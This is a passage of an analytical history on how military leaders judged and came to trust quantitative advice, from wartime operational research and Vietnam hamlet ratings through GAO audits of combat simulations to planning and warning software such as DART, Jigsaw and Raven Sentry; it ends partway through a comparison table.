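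Cherwell's defenders can say that he meant only to show that bombing could do great damage, and it did. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that air attack had made 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war. Correcting his fivefold overestimate probably wouldn't have changed the decision either. Britain had few other ways to strike Germany in 1942, and even Tizard, who doubted that bombing could be decisive on the scale available, told Cherwell that he did not fundamentally oppose it. The government accepted Cherwell's calculation because it supported its existing policy.

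Blackett's side got some of the aircraft it wanted, but hardly through argument. McCue writes that Blackett's analyses "could gain no traction" amid disputes between services and allies, and that the allocation ended up close to right because the Americans insisted on how American-built bombers should be used.

### McNamara's Pentagon

Robert McNamara had done statistical work for the US Army Air Forces during the war and later became president of Ford. When he became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought in economists from RAND, a research corporation set up to advise the Air Force. One of them, Charles Hitch, reorganised the budget. Under the previous administration, each service had received a share of a fixed total and had largely chosen its own programmes. Hitch grouped spending by purpose and projected it five years ahead, so Air Force bombers had to compete with Navy missile submarines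 for the job of deterring a nuclear attack.

Another RAND economist, Alain Enthoven, ran the comparisons. Systems analysis was a way to work out which forces to buy, whereas operational research had mostly been about using existing forces better. Analysts stated an objective, listed different ways of meeting it, and estimated what each would cost over its whole life, including crews and maintenance. They then looked for the point at which spending more added little effect.

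Nuclear weapons gave the clearest example. According to figures that McNamara gave Congress in 1968, 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill 30% of its people and destroy 76% of its industry. With 800 warheads, the figures would be 39% and 77%. Doubling the attack would add nine percentage points to the share of people killed but only one to the share of industry destroyed, and McNamara used figures like these to resist demands for larger forces. But he had to judge for himself how much destruction was enough to deter Soviet leaders, because the figures didn't measure that.

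Civilian leaders had good reason to like systems analysis. It required somebody to write down the assumptions behind a general's request, which let a secretary with no experience of command question it. Western planners had long credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions, about ten times the American number. Enthoven's analysts pointed out that the Soviet army had only about twice as many soldiers, so it could not have ten times as many comparable divisions. Many Soviet divisions were small or undermanned. The correction was sound, and it also suited the administration, which wanted to show that NATO could defend Europe without immediately using nuclear weapons.

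Many officers saw civilians taking over their profession. General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 of "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defence intellectuals. The better objections were that analysts gave too much weight to what they could count and neglected leadership and surprise, and that whoever chose the assumptions largely determined the answer. Officers weren't neutral either, because McNamara had rejected programmes their services badly wanted, such as the B-70 bomber.

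Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in his office, argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that analysis was meant to inform judgement by showing leaders which assumptions a conclusion depended on. A service that disliked an assumption could change it and rerun the calculation. They also doubted that experience of past wars taught much about nuclear war, which no officer had fought. Their reply answers the charge that analysts wanted to abolish judgement. It deals less well with the complaint about power, because the services had to argue their case before McNamara, who was Enthoven's superior and already favoured his methods. Where a comparison rested on a model of a whole campaign, a kind that auditors later criticised, changing the assumptions showed only how the model behaved.

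Enthoven and Smith said the trouble in Vietnam was too little analysis. Their office had played a small part in running the war. In 1967 its analysts concluded that the enemy started most firefights and could therefore limit its own losses. This finding undermined the American plan to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, but the commanders in Saigon kept to the plan.

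### Scoring the hamlets

The war's best-known numbers came from two other reporting systems, one for each main American policy, which Travis (1990) describes in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*. Counts of enemy strength measured progress in killing the enemy. The Hamlet Evaluation System measured pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government. It combined a population database with monthly surveys and was highly controversial even at the time, according to Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*.

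American advisers in each district filled in the questionnaires, as ctrlall's *Glossary* (2024) notes. In the original version, an adviser graded each hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators, nine for security and nine for development, and a computer averaged the grades. Hamlets under enemy control got a V. Officials usually counted everyone living in A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure".

Averaging could hide poor security, which a commander most needed to know about. For example, a hamlet might have a new school and a clinic but also guerrilla visits most nights. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, it might score 2 on every security indicator and 4 on every development indicator. Its average would then be 3, or a C, and its people would count as relatively secure. The country also had more than 12,000 hamlets, and an adviser might have to grade about fifty a month, including many he had not visited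 recently.

In January 1968, officials said that 67% of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure areas. At the end of the month, the enemy attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in the Tet Offensive. The figure fell only to about 60%, but public confidence in such figures fell much further. Although the rating system behind the figure assessed conditions in hamlets and not the enemy's ability to attack cities, officials had used it as evidence that the US was winning.

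The Army Concept Team in Vietnam examined the system that spring in its *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). After a revision in 1970, advisers were asked for more factual answers, and a computer scored them using weights the advisers didn't know. This made it harder for advisers to aim for a particular grade. Hunt, in *New Directions*, writes that the Nixon White House still found the results vague and ambiguous, and knew that the public was sceptical of claims based on them. Henry Kissinger's staff nevertheless used the data to build their own measure of who controlled the countryside.

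That may have been the sensible response. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later study of civil war, used the hamlet data and found that killings of civilians varied with each side's control of territory, much as existing theory predicted. Pure noise would be unlikely to produce such a pattern, so the ratings apparently captured real differences between places, even though the national percentage was a poor guide to the war.

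### What earned the trust

Accuracy can't have been the main reason leaders first accepted this advice, since they had to decide before they knew whether it was right. Accuracy did help analysts keep their standing where results came back quickly, as with depth charges. On larger questions, leaders' acceptance of advice did not always match its accuracy. The government accepted Cherwell's incorrect calculation, and Enthoven's finding about firefights changed little although it was probably right.

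Access to leaders got analysts a hearing and helped them ask useful questions, but it didn't protect them from error. Cherwell had better access than any of his critics, and his answer also supported the existing policy. That kind of usefulness explains much of the trust in the bombing calculation and the hamlet percentages, and some of the trust in systems analysis. It doesn't explain the convoy decision, where the Admiralty reversed its own doctrine. In that case the advice took few resources to follow, and the Navy badly wanted to lose fewer ships, an aim it shared with the analysts and that both could measure.

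These cases are also the ones people wrote down. Larnder noted that his section gave much of its advice by word of mouth or in notes on files, so everyday reliance left few records. The reports that did circulate could be misleading. He advised that if a study found both the best way to use some equipment and that the command had been using it badly, analysts should rewrite the version for outsiders so that nobody could infer the misuse.

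Other evidence is missing. Waters, who helped write the Navy's internal history of the campaign, learned that staff in Liverpool had burned the U-boat tracking plots on the night of victory in Europe. Commanders-in-chief had been excused from keeping war diaries of their thoughts and decisions, and the Admiralty forbade its historians to criticise anyone. Waters also accuses Cherwell of distorting shipping statistics by having ships lost after leaving their convoys counted as convoy losses, but he didn't know whether the file that would prove it had survived. Lloyd and colleagues couldn't trace a paper in which, according to one officer's memoir, the naval staff considered giving up convoys in March 1943.

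Vietnam left the opposite problem. The US National Archives holds hamlet data files covering 1967 to 1974, according to its *HES70 Technical Documentation* (2023). A historian can look up the grade a hamlet received in a given month, but can't tell from the grade alone whether the adviser believed it, or whether anyone in Washington would have decided differently if it had been lower.

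## Official audits of combat simulations

After McNamara's systems analysis, Pentagon staffs came to use simulations of whole campaigns when they argued about what forces to buy. Auditors can examine such models while their makers are still at work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress and became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, reviewed them several times. In the early 1970s, a GAO inquiry into computer war games found that many models needed improvement.

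For GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980), auditors reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles, interviewed officials and analysts, and compared four simulations of a war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. They contrasted such models with the formula for an artillery shell's range, which physicists have tested and anyone can check by firing the gun. No tested theory shows what forces NATO needs, so two analysts with the same facts can build plausible models that disagree, and nobody can prove either wrong. GAO called such problems "squishy", borrowing the term from the analyst Ralph Strauch.

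### A battle that turns on one number

Several combat models draw on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester introduced in 1914. His square law describes aimed fire, in which each unit shoots at a chosen enemy and moves on to another once it has destroyed the first. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on the two sides, and let each of A's units destroy enemies *E* times as fast as each of B's. With a suitable unit of time,

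d*A*/d*t* = −*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −*EA*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a relation between the starting numbers, *A*₀ and *B*₀, and the numbers left at any later moment:

*E*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *B*₀² − *B*².

Suppose A has 1,000 units and B has 1,200. If A's units are 1.5 times as effective, *EA*₀² is 1,500,000 and *B*₀² is 1,440,000, so A wins. It has √(60,000/1.5) = 200 units left when it destroys the last of B's. If an analyst lowers the estimate of effectiveness by 10%, to 1.35, *EA*₀² falls to 1,350,000, and B destroys all of A's units with √90,000 = 300 of its own left. The sides are evenly matched when A's units are 1.44 times as effective.

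Lanchester also proposed a linear law for unaimed fire, in which units shoot into an area without knowing whether they have hit anything. The number of units matters less under this law because the equation uses *A* and *B* instead of their squares.

| A's relative effectiveness | Aimed fire (square law) | Unaimed fire (linear law) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A wins with 200 left | A wins with 200 left |
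| 1.35 | B wins with 300 left | A wins with 111 left |

The modellers disagreed about which law to use. According to GAO, one of the four simulations applied the linear law to missiles firing at attack aircraft, while another applied an approximation of the square law. The auditors said they didn't know which was correct.

Real armies rarely fight to the last unit, so modellers add breakpoints, the percentage of losses at which a side gives up. In the battle that A wins at 1.5, if both sides break at 30% losses, B gives up first, when A has already lost nearly 29%. If A breaks at 25% instead, A withdraws first and B wins. GAO warned that a small change to a single breakpoint could reverse the policy conclusion drawn from a model, and nobody had a good theory of why battles end.

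The square law has some historical support. In 1954 a researcher named Engel fitted it to the battle of Iwo Jima and matched the American losses very closely. But many other studies contradicted the finding, and Engel himself cautioned against treating his result as proof of the theory.

### Where the numbers came from

The auditors also traced where the inputs came from. One simulation, IDAGAM, took its casualty rates from 37 engagements in the Second World War and Korea. Fifteen of them were on Okinawa and only two in France, though the model was meant to predict a tank war in Germany. In another, CEM, a correction called the k-factor largely set the level of losses. Analysts chose its value to make the model reproduce the result of a war game, a field experiment or a more detailed simulation, but they kept no record of the values or the scenarios behind them.

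The models' rates of advance were originally based on historical data, but after years of adjustment they had little traceable connection to it. NATO countries used rates that differed by a factor of three to five, enough to change any estimate of how much time the alliance would have to bring in reserves.

The Secretary of Defense's office used a modified version of a third simulation, LULEJIAN, and the changes were recorded only in an analyst's personal notes. An analyst there, working entirely alone, also ran a LULEJIAN model to work out how many tanks the US should keep in reserve for a war, and the study went to senior leaders.

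The Pentagon responded that leaders did not depend heavily on particular models. It said that models were used in studies, and that each study's director judged how much weight to give their results. GAO agreed that senior leaders saw the studies rather than the models. This is only partly reassuring, because a director can't allow for an assumption that nobody wrote down, and a secretary of defense who sees only the study is even less likely to know about it. The Pentagon said it would spot-check studies and was already building a shared database, but it rejected making the Joint Chiefs' organisation a centre for all defence analysis as impractical. It also pointed to an existing directive that required each study to document its assumptions and data, although LULEJIAN's missing documentation suggests that the directive had little effect.

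### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Pentagon now has a formal procedure for deciding whether a model is fit to use, set out in DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024). Suppose a staff wants to use a convoy simulation to decide whether to send most of an army's fuel by one road or split it evenly between two. The staff would first write down the intended use, including that decision, how they will run the model and which outputs they will examine. They would then set standards for the model, perhaps that simulated deliveries should come within 10% of recorded ones.

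The next step is verification, which checks that the program does what its designers specified. If lorries are supposed to stop when they run out of fuel, the staff can enter a lorry with no fuel and see whether it keeps moving. For validation, they might enter last month's roads, vehicles and attacks and compare the simulated deliveries with the real ones. A model can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it closes the northern road one day in ten, as its designers intended, when attacks really close it one day in three.

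Finally, a named person or organisation decides whether to accredit the model, which means certifying it as acceptable for that particular use. The record must show the version, the data sources, the checks and their results, and the model's limitations and risks. Accreditation for choosing next month's fuel plan doesn't extend to forecasting how long the war will last. The instruction also requires verification and validation throughout a model's life, in proportion to the importance and risk of the decision.

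Simulations of future wars are hard to validate because there are no records to compare them with. Field trials can provide some of the missing evidence, though they can't reproduce a theatre-wide war. When the Army compared a field experiment on anti-tank missiles with Carmonette, a detailed simulation of battalion combat, it found significant errors in the simulation's lines of sight, which determine who can see and shoot at whom.

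GAO's *DOD Simulations* (1987) set out 14 factors for judging a simulation and applied them to three that the Army used for air defence. ADAGE and Carmonette informed decisions about the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, and COMO III simulated the Stinger missile. The auditors found some good practice. For instance, analysts had run Carmonette through more than 50 scenarios, and the reports on each simulation discussed its strengths and weaknesses fairly fully. But the auditors found no formal record of verification for any of the three, and no comparison of the results for either weapon with operational tests.

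The Army had tried to validate ADAGE by comparing it with Carmonette. Their results differed at first, then came reasonably close when analysts gave the two models more similar inputs and scenarios. Later changes to Carmonette made the results diverge again, and nobody could explain why. Even lasting agreement would have been weak evidence, since related models can share a mistake. A 1973 review found that close air support had no effect on the battle in two running, documented Pentagon models, ATLAS and its successor GACAM I. The terms for it cancelled out in the mathematics, which nobody had noticed before the review.

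Repeating a simulation doesn't solve this problem either. ADAGE's analysts ran each scenario in one part of the model 500 times, which put their average within 1 or 2% of the figure that unlimited runs would have given. Carmonette's analysts usually managed 10 runs, and COMO III's made one. ADAGE's extra runs gave a more precise estimate of the model's own average result, but they couldn't correct errors in the model, such as a wrong kill probability.

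GAO concluded that basing major purchases directly on these results would be imprudent unless the weaknesses were corrected, though the results could help identify possible problems with a weapon. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations and agreed fully with 19 of its 21 findings, but complained that three cases were too few to generalise from. GAO replied that it had meant only to show that such an assessment was possible. GAO had also found no guidance from the Secretary's office on judging a simulation's credibility. The Pentagon issued an instruction on the subject more than eight years later, in April 1996, and replaced it with DoD Instruction 5000.61 in 2003.

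### Comparing options instead of predicting wars

In September 1990 an American news magazine reported official estimates that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would leave 20,000 to 30,000 US troops dead or wounded. The actual number was under 1,000. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical battles, says the media traced the estimates to Pentagon computer models. The administration wouldn't comment on them at the time, so it is hard to say whether the error came from the equations or the assumed scenario.

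Defenders of combat models would call this a misuse, because models are for comparing options and exposing assumptions. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* makes a careful case of this kind, listing logically sound ways to use models that an analyst finds realistic enough even though data contradict them or they are grossly implausible in some respect. The 1980 audit similarly described models as "givers of insight".

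The defence is partly convincing. An analyst who doesn't know whether fire will be aimed or unaimed can still learn from the table above that A wins under both laws at 1.5. At 1.35, whether A wins depends on the law, so the Army can see what to study next.

Comparing options with a model is safe, though, only if the model's errors affect them all alike. Suppose a minister can buy 15% more tanks or make the existing ones 25% more effective for the same money. Under the square law, the larger force is 1.15² = 1.32 times as strong and the improved one 1.25 times, so buying more tanks is better. Under the linear law, the figures are 1.15 and 1.25, so improving the existing ones is better.

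Modellers have also been wrong about which errors cancel out. Some justified leaving out weather on the grounds that it affects both armies, but GAO pointed out that bad weather can slow an attacker and give the defender time to bring up troops. GAO also cited Farrell and Freedman's finding that the choice between two weapons could reverse when analysts switched to an equally likely scenario.

The choice of what to measure can also reverse a comparison. Early in the Second World War, guns on British merchant ships protected them by spoiling the attacking pilots' aim. Of the ships attacked, 10% of those with this protection sank, against 25% of those without it. But the guns looked like a waste when judged by aircraft shot down, because the gunners shot down only about 4% of the aircraft that attacked them.

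In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) shared the defenders' view of what models are for, but thought the Pentagon's way of developing and using them was "fatally flawed". Their RAND paper grew out of a December 1989 workshop with a small group of scientists and analysts who had built and used military models. It is based on these insiders' experience, not a systematic sample, and Davis and Blumenthal acknowledged that the field had also had successes.

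However, their examples are hard to dismiss. In 1989 NATO officials considering deep force cuts asked how few divisions could still cover the front. Analysts gave answers from 15 to 45, and at first didn't mention the uncertainty or the disagreement. Military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Officers playing large war games "learned" that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers, partly because the models understated the effects of surprise and manoeuvre. When the US was considering an offensive against Iraq in November 1990, most of the models analysts were using had been built around American defence.

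Davis and Blumenthal wanted the Pentagon to set up an Office of Military Science that would sponsor research on combat and help people compare models. They didn't want it to approve models centrally, because they thought that would lead to "bureaucratic mischief", and they doubted that "validation" was the right word for something so uncertain. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had sponsored their paper. By early 1991 it and the Defense Secretary's office had begun new modelling initiatives, but Davis and Blumenthal thought these did not go far enough.

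### From doubtful numbers to missing options

A quarter of a century later, the Pentagon was still relying on large campaign simulations to justify its choice of weapons. Hanley, a former submarine officer and Pentagon official, had spent years analysing campaigns and running war games. His *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (2017) argues on methodological grounds that such a simulation is valid only if three conditions hold. The modellers must have removed human uncertainty, for example by fixing in advance what commanders will do. They must know the probability of moving from each state of the battle to the next. Those probabilities must depend only on the present state, which means that nobody in the simulated war learns from earlier events.

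Air combat gives one reason to doubt that modellers can separate human behaviour from the performance of equipment. Hanley cites research by Barry Watts, who found that 80 to 90% of the pilots shot down in Korea and Vietnam did not see their attackers until it was too late to react. A model built around radars and missiles would leave out the main cause of these losses. Hanley wanted the Pentagon to gradually stop relying on big campaign models and return to the wartime practice of observing operations, modelling them, proposing changes and observing again. War games would supply the human decisions, though he thought their findings also needed to be checked by other methods. In 2015, two of the Pentagon's most senior leaders had called for a revival of war gaming.

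For GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019), auditors reviewed the Pentagon's guidance, the analytic products it had developed since 2012 and examples of the services' own studies. They also interviewed officials from the four services, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's policy and cost-assessment offices. Since 2002 the Pentagon had run a process meant to give everyone common scenarios and data, much as GAO had urged in 1980. But the products were so detailed and cumbersome that staff didn't keep them complete and up to date. The services generally tested forces close to those they already planned to buy, and left key assumptions unchanged. Nobody was responsible for comparing options across the services, such as more Army brigades against more Navy ships.

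Those findings weaken the defenders' reply more than any faulty equation does, because comparing options with models requires putting real alternatives into them. Part of the obstacle was institutional. Former civilian analysts told Inside Defense that tension between their offices and the Joint Staff, though healthy, often contributed to gridlock (*Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*). The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, which were to update the products, require the services to explore alternatives and find a way to analyse forces jointly, but GAO noted that earlier reforms had failed.

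### AI inside the simulation

AI can now play the enemy in a simulation or propose plans to test. Army Technology, a trade publication, warns that troops may train against AI-controlled units that behave unlike real ones, and that commanders may carry the wrong lessons into later decisions. This risk isn't new, since the officers Davis and Blumenthal described had learned wrong lessons from models without such AI. But AI can search a model far more thoroughly than a staff can, so a flaw in the model does more damage. If a program tries 10,000 plans and recommends the one with the highest simulated score, that plan will often have scored well because of errors in the model. A program searching for good plans in ATLAS would have found no reason to use close air support.

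Test results for such tools therefore need careful reading. The high share of viable options in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment is evidence of how an AI tool performed in a simulated battle, but not of whether that battle resembled a real one.

DoD Instruction 5000.61 requires the Pentagon to verify, validate and accredit the simulations it uses to support decisions, and to keep a record of that work. It makes no exception for simulations that contain AI. The Pentagon has to share the record, inside or outside the government, only "as applicable". The public may therefore never see the results, and their absence wouldn't show that the Pentagon had skipped the work.

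## Case histories of planning and warning tools

While Pentagon staffs argued over simulations of hypothetical wars, planners adopted other software for everyday work, such as scheduling ships and tankers, where they could see the results within hours or days. Several of these tools have detailed histories, but most of the accounts come from people who built, bought or oversaw them.

### DART and the Gulf deployment

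After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US began moving an army to Saudi Arabia. US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, kept its plans in databases. Each record described one unit or load, with its origin, ports, destination, dates and means of transport. A medium-sized plan had about 7,000 records and a large one 40,000.

Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) explain in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* that the existing software was slow and awkward. After running a transport simulation, planners often waited days before they could act on the results. Creating or changing a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for.

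DART put the database, an editor and the simulation on one workstation. A planner could pick out a group of records, such as every unit due at a certain port in a certain week, and change them all with one command. Built-in checks found records with dates out of order or with cargo assigned to aircraft that couldn't carry it. The planner then entered the available aircraft, ships and ports, and even the expected status of the Suez Canal, and ran the simulation. Graphs compared the simulated deliveries with the plan, so the planner could make changes and try again, with each round taking minutes.

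DART came out of DARPA's research on AI planning, in which a program receives a goal and works out a series of actions to reach it. During the deployment, however, people wrote the plans, and DART helped them edit and test them. Researchers connected DART to an AI planner called SOCAP for a demonstration at US Central Command and the Pentagon in January 1992, almost a year after the fighting ended. In December 1992, DART still lacked the part that would build a plan from a list of forces.

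The simulation wasn't new either. DART ran RAPIDSIM, one of four models that planners already used, and a variant of it. Berliner and his colleagues complained that the older tools gave rough estimates at best. Running one of them faster lets planners compare more alternatives, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Because DART used a model planners knew, they didn't have to trust an unfamiliar one, and DART's reports looked much like those they were used to.

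The project moved quickly. An officer at DARPA proposed work on crisis planning in May 1990, and on 30 October Transcom set out how it would use DART. The contractors finished a test report and a user's manual on 16 November, and Transcom and US European Command used the software that winter. From January to October 1991 the project held twelve review meetings, about one a fortnight during the war, and users could report faults or propose changes. Planners could experiment with a plan at little risk, because the simulation worked on a copy and they could undo recent edits.

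### The claim that DART repaid its research

DART is best known for the claim that it paid for decades of AI research. In *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), the US Commerce Department wrote that DART had "reportedly" more than offset everything the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) had spent on AI in 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the Commerce Department but omitted "reportedly" and broadened the claim, writing that DART had paid back all the US government's investment in AI over that period.

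The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) contains a weaker version. It cites a 1994 report that paraphrased a former director of the agency as saying that DART had "justified" the agency's entire investment in AI. The director was Victor Reis, who held the post from April 1990 to June 1991 and so had sponsored the project himself. Whether DART justified the investment is a matter of judgement, but the claim that it repaid the money needs a calculation, and none of these three passages contains one.

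A rough calculation shows how much DART would have had to save. The Commerce Department put the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994, or $625 million over five years. A typical airlift mission to the Gulf cost $280,000, according to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, so DART would have had to save about 2,200 missions to repay those five years alone. That is nearly a tenth of the roughly 25,000 missions flown by August 1991, many of them before DART was ready. Savings on ships could account for some of the $625 million, but a claim of savings this large needs evidence.

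Planners also used other software for the deployment. The Military Airlift Command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed ADANS, a separate system for scheduling the airlift, within three months. The Commerce Department credited another program, AALPS, with cutting the time to plan how cargo fits and balances inside aircraft from about a week to an hour. Transcom and other commands kept using DART extensively after the deployment, in exercises, special studies and crises, which is better evidence of its value.

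### Replacing the whiteboard at Al Udeid

The US air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar had a smaller but similar problem. Its planners used magnets and marker pens on a whiteboard to work out which tankers would refuel which aircraft, and where and when. One officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if a change came in two hours into the job, they might have to wipe the board and start again.

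In 2017 the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, then called DIUx, helped produce a replacement called Jigsaw in less than four months. When a planner moves an icon on the screen, the program works out how much fuel the tanker has left and what airspace is available. It also reports scheduling errors. As with DART, people still did much of the planning, and the Air Force added more automation later.

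Both accounts agree that Jigsaw saved a lot of work, but their figures differ. According to the U.S. Department of War, planning a day of tanker missions took five people 8 to 12 hours before Jigsaw and three people 4 to 5 hours with it. This cut the labour from 40–60 hours to 12–15. Acquisition Talk's *The story of US Air Force's Kessel Run* (2021) gives a larger proportional saving, from six people working 8 hours to one person working 3.

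The fuel figures vary even more. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air war from Al Udeid, told Breaking Defense that Jigsaw was saving 350,000 pounds of fuel a week. In 2018 Air Force officials estimated 400,000 to 500,000 pounds a week, worth up to $1 million. Federal News Network later reported 200,000 gallons a week, or about 1.3 million pounds. Jigsaw may have been saving more by then, or someone may have confused pounds with gallons.

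Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that develops Jigsaw, has put the total saving at more than $500 million, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Kessel Run delivers JIGSAW to NATO forces*. Jigsaw went into use in April 2017, about 230 weeks before NATO's trials of it in September 2021. Saving $1 million a week over that period would total $230 million, and the Department of War's higher figure of $200,000 a day would give about $320 million. Savings at other bases might account for the rest.

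Planners could see that the job now ended by lunchtime, even without an exact total. They could check a tanker's fuel by hand if they doubted Jigsaw, and go back to the whiteboard if it failed. The developers sometimes delivered changes within a couple of days. The centre came to use Jigsaw for every refuelling mission it ran.

NATO bought the software in late 2020. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Clow, who handled the sale, told ExecutiveGov that the best evidence was a user who says "I trust this" and no longer needs the old method. Giving up the old method is good evidence of reliance, but Clow's own figures are less convincing because they conflict. He described planning as 800% faster but also as taking half the time, which would make it only 100% faster.

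### Expert systems in the cockpit and at Pearl Harbor

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a large research programme. To win money from Congress, its director promised military applications, including a "Pilot's Associate" for combat aircraft and systems to help commanders manage battles. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how differently these projects turned out.

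The Pilot's Associate was to combine five expert systems that would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. Development began in 1986, with DARPA providing $13.2 million for a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million for one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies were willing to pay half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

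In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, but the engineers expected faster computers to solve that. After another successful demonstration in 1989, the Air Force hoped to have the system flying missions within a few years.

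By about 1991 it was clear this wouldn't happen. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers made the advice more coherent by representing the pilot's plans and goals explicitly, but they couldn't get the system to recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where the aircraft would end up. The project's Air Force managers also reported a lack of techniques for verifying and validating such systems. Later work used some of what the engineers learned, but the Pilot's Associate never reached an operational cockpit.

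A naval project in the same programme did much better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, developers set up a test room near the operations centre and fed it the same data the headquarters received. They isolated it so that a mistake couldn't affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians tried the first expert system there from June 1986 and told the developers what to fix. By 1987 the system could cut some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, and the Navy was using it to help monitor ships in the Pacific.

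Users also helped to design the Pilot's Associate, so their involvement can't explain why only the Navy's system succeeded. The Navy's system took over work that already took staff many hours, and officers could compare its answers with their own on real data. The Pilot's Associate had to interpret an enemy's manoeuvres within seconds, and its main successes came in simulations. It wasn't good enough to use in combat, so pilots hardly had the chance to distrust it there.

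Another difficulty for AirLand Battle Management, the Army's part of the programme, was writing down what a good land commander knows. In a related Army project, War College students supplied the expertise for a program that would plan operations for a corps, a formation of several divisions. They thought the finished system might need between 20,000 and 50,000 rules. Programmers would have to get each rule from an expert, and somebody would then have to check that the rules worked together.

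### Warnings of attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry, a later system, learned from data instead of following experts' rules. Thomas Spahr, an Army officer who had worked in intelligence at the NATO-led headquarters in Kabul, describes it in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the Army War College journal *Parameters*. Intelligence officers and commercial engineers developed the system in 2019 and 2020 to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. American forces were leaving, and the headquarters was losing many of the people and sources it had used to anticipate them.

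Raven Sentry looked for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks. It combined records of past attacks with mostly public information, such as the weather, the calendar, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. Even old records were useful, because insurgents often returned to places and routes that fighters had used against the Soviet army in the 1980s. When enough warning signs were present in one place, the system issued a warning, which analysts could then check against other intelligence.

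By October 2020 its managers put its accuracy at about 70%. Spahr considered the system about as accurate as human analysts but much faster. If the 70% figure means that attacks followed 70 of 100 warnings, a commander would still need to know how many attacks came without a warning. If there were 140 attacks in the same period, for instance, the system would have missed half of them. The precision of the warnings also matters, since an attack somewhere in a province this month is easier to predict than one on a certain town tomorrow.

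Warnings can also change the events they predict. If a garrison doubles its guards after a warning and the insurgents call off their attack, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Tanker planners don't have this problem, because forecasting the fuel in a tanker doesn't change the amount.

Raven Sentry's users therefore had less certain feedback than Jigsaw's, and relied on the tool in a more limited way. They used its warnings to decide where to look, then made their own assessment before advising a commander. Spahr gives much of the credit to leaders who tolerated failure while the team was learning, and to the urgency that the withdrawal created. He also cautions that enemies will learn to deceive such systems. The project ended when the US left Afghanistan in August 2021, before anyone could see whether the tool's accuracy would last.

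### Tools from the 2026 Iran war

When the US began Operation Epic Fury against Iran in February 2026, Transcom moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building to the floor of its operations centre. When staff brought them a problem, the team had 24 hours to build a first version of a tool, which they then improved as users commented. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they made about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all of which ran in the Maven Smart System.

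One app searched State Department cables for news that could affect Transcom, such as restrictions on bases or overflights, and summarised it. Another gave Transcom's commander a summary of the previous day's movements, including late ones, in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, said that four or five people used to spend hours preparing the same information. His figures measure how fast the summary appears, but not how often it leaves out something important. Staff who know that a flight was late can notice if the summary omits it, but they would find it harder to notice that the first app had missed an overflight restriction in hundreds of pages of cables that nobody had read.

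Air Force Special Operations Command used AI to get warnings about Iranian threats to its crews faster. Much of the intelligence was Top Secret, and people had to convert it to a lower classification before sending it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station, which took 20 to 30 minutes. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee in May that a small team in the command had automated the process from the first day of the war and cut it to two or three seconds (Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). People now supervised the process instead of handling every step.

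Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but the report of his testimony doesn't include the data. The claim is hard to check because nobody can observe how many aircraft Iran would have shot down without the warnings. It is easier to show why speed matters. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a slow warning may arrive after the aircraft has passed the missile battery.

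The tool could get a crew killed by leaving out a threat, or expose a secret source by releasing too much. The command accepted those risks because the human process had a serious risk of its own. The tool also gave crews information they already wanted and left them to decide how to fly.

### Comparing the cases

| Tool | Result users could see | When errors showed | Can an error be undone? | Role of users |
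|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Analysis in minutes, not days | Minutes for bad data, longer for late cargo | Easily, until the cargo leaves | Regular reviews and change requests |
| Jigsaw | Fewer planners and less fuel | Usually the same day | Usually | Quick changes at their request |
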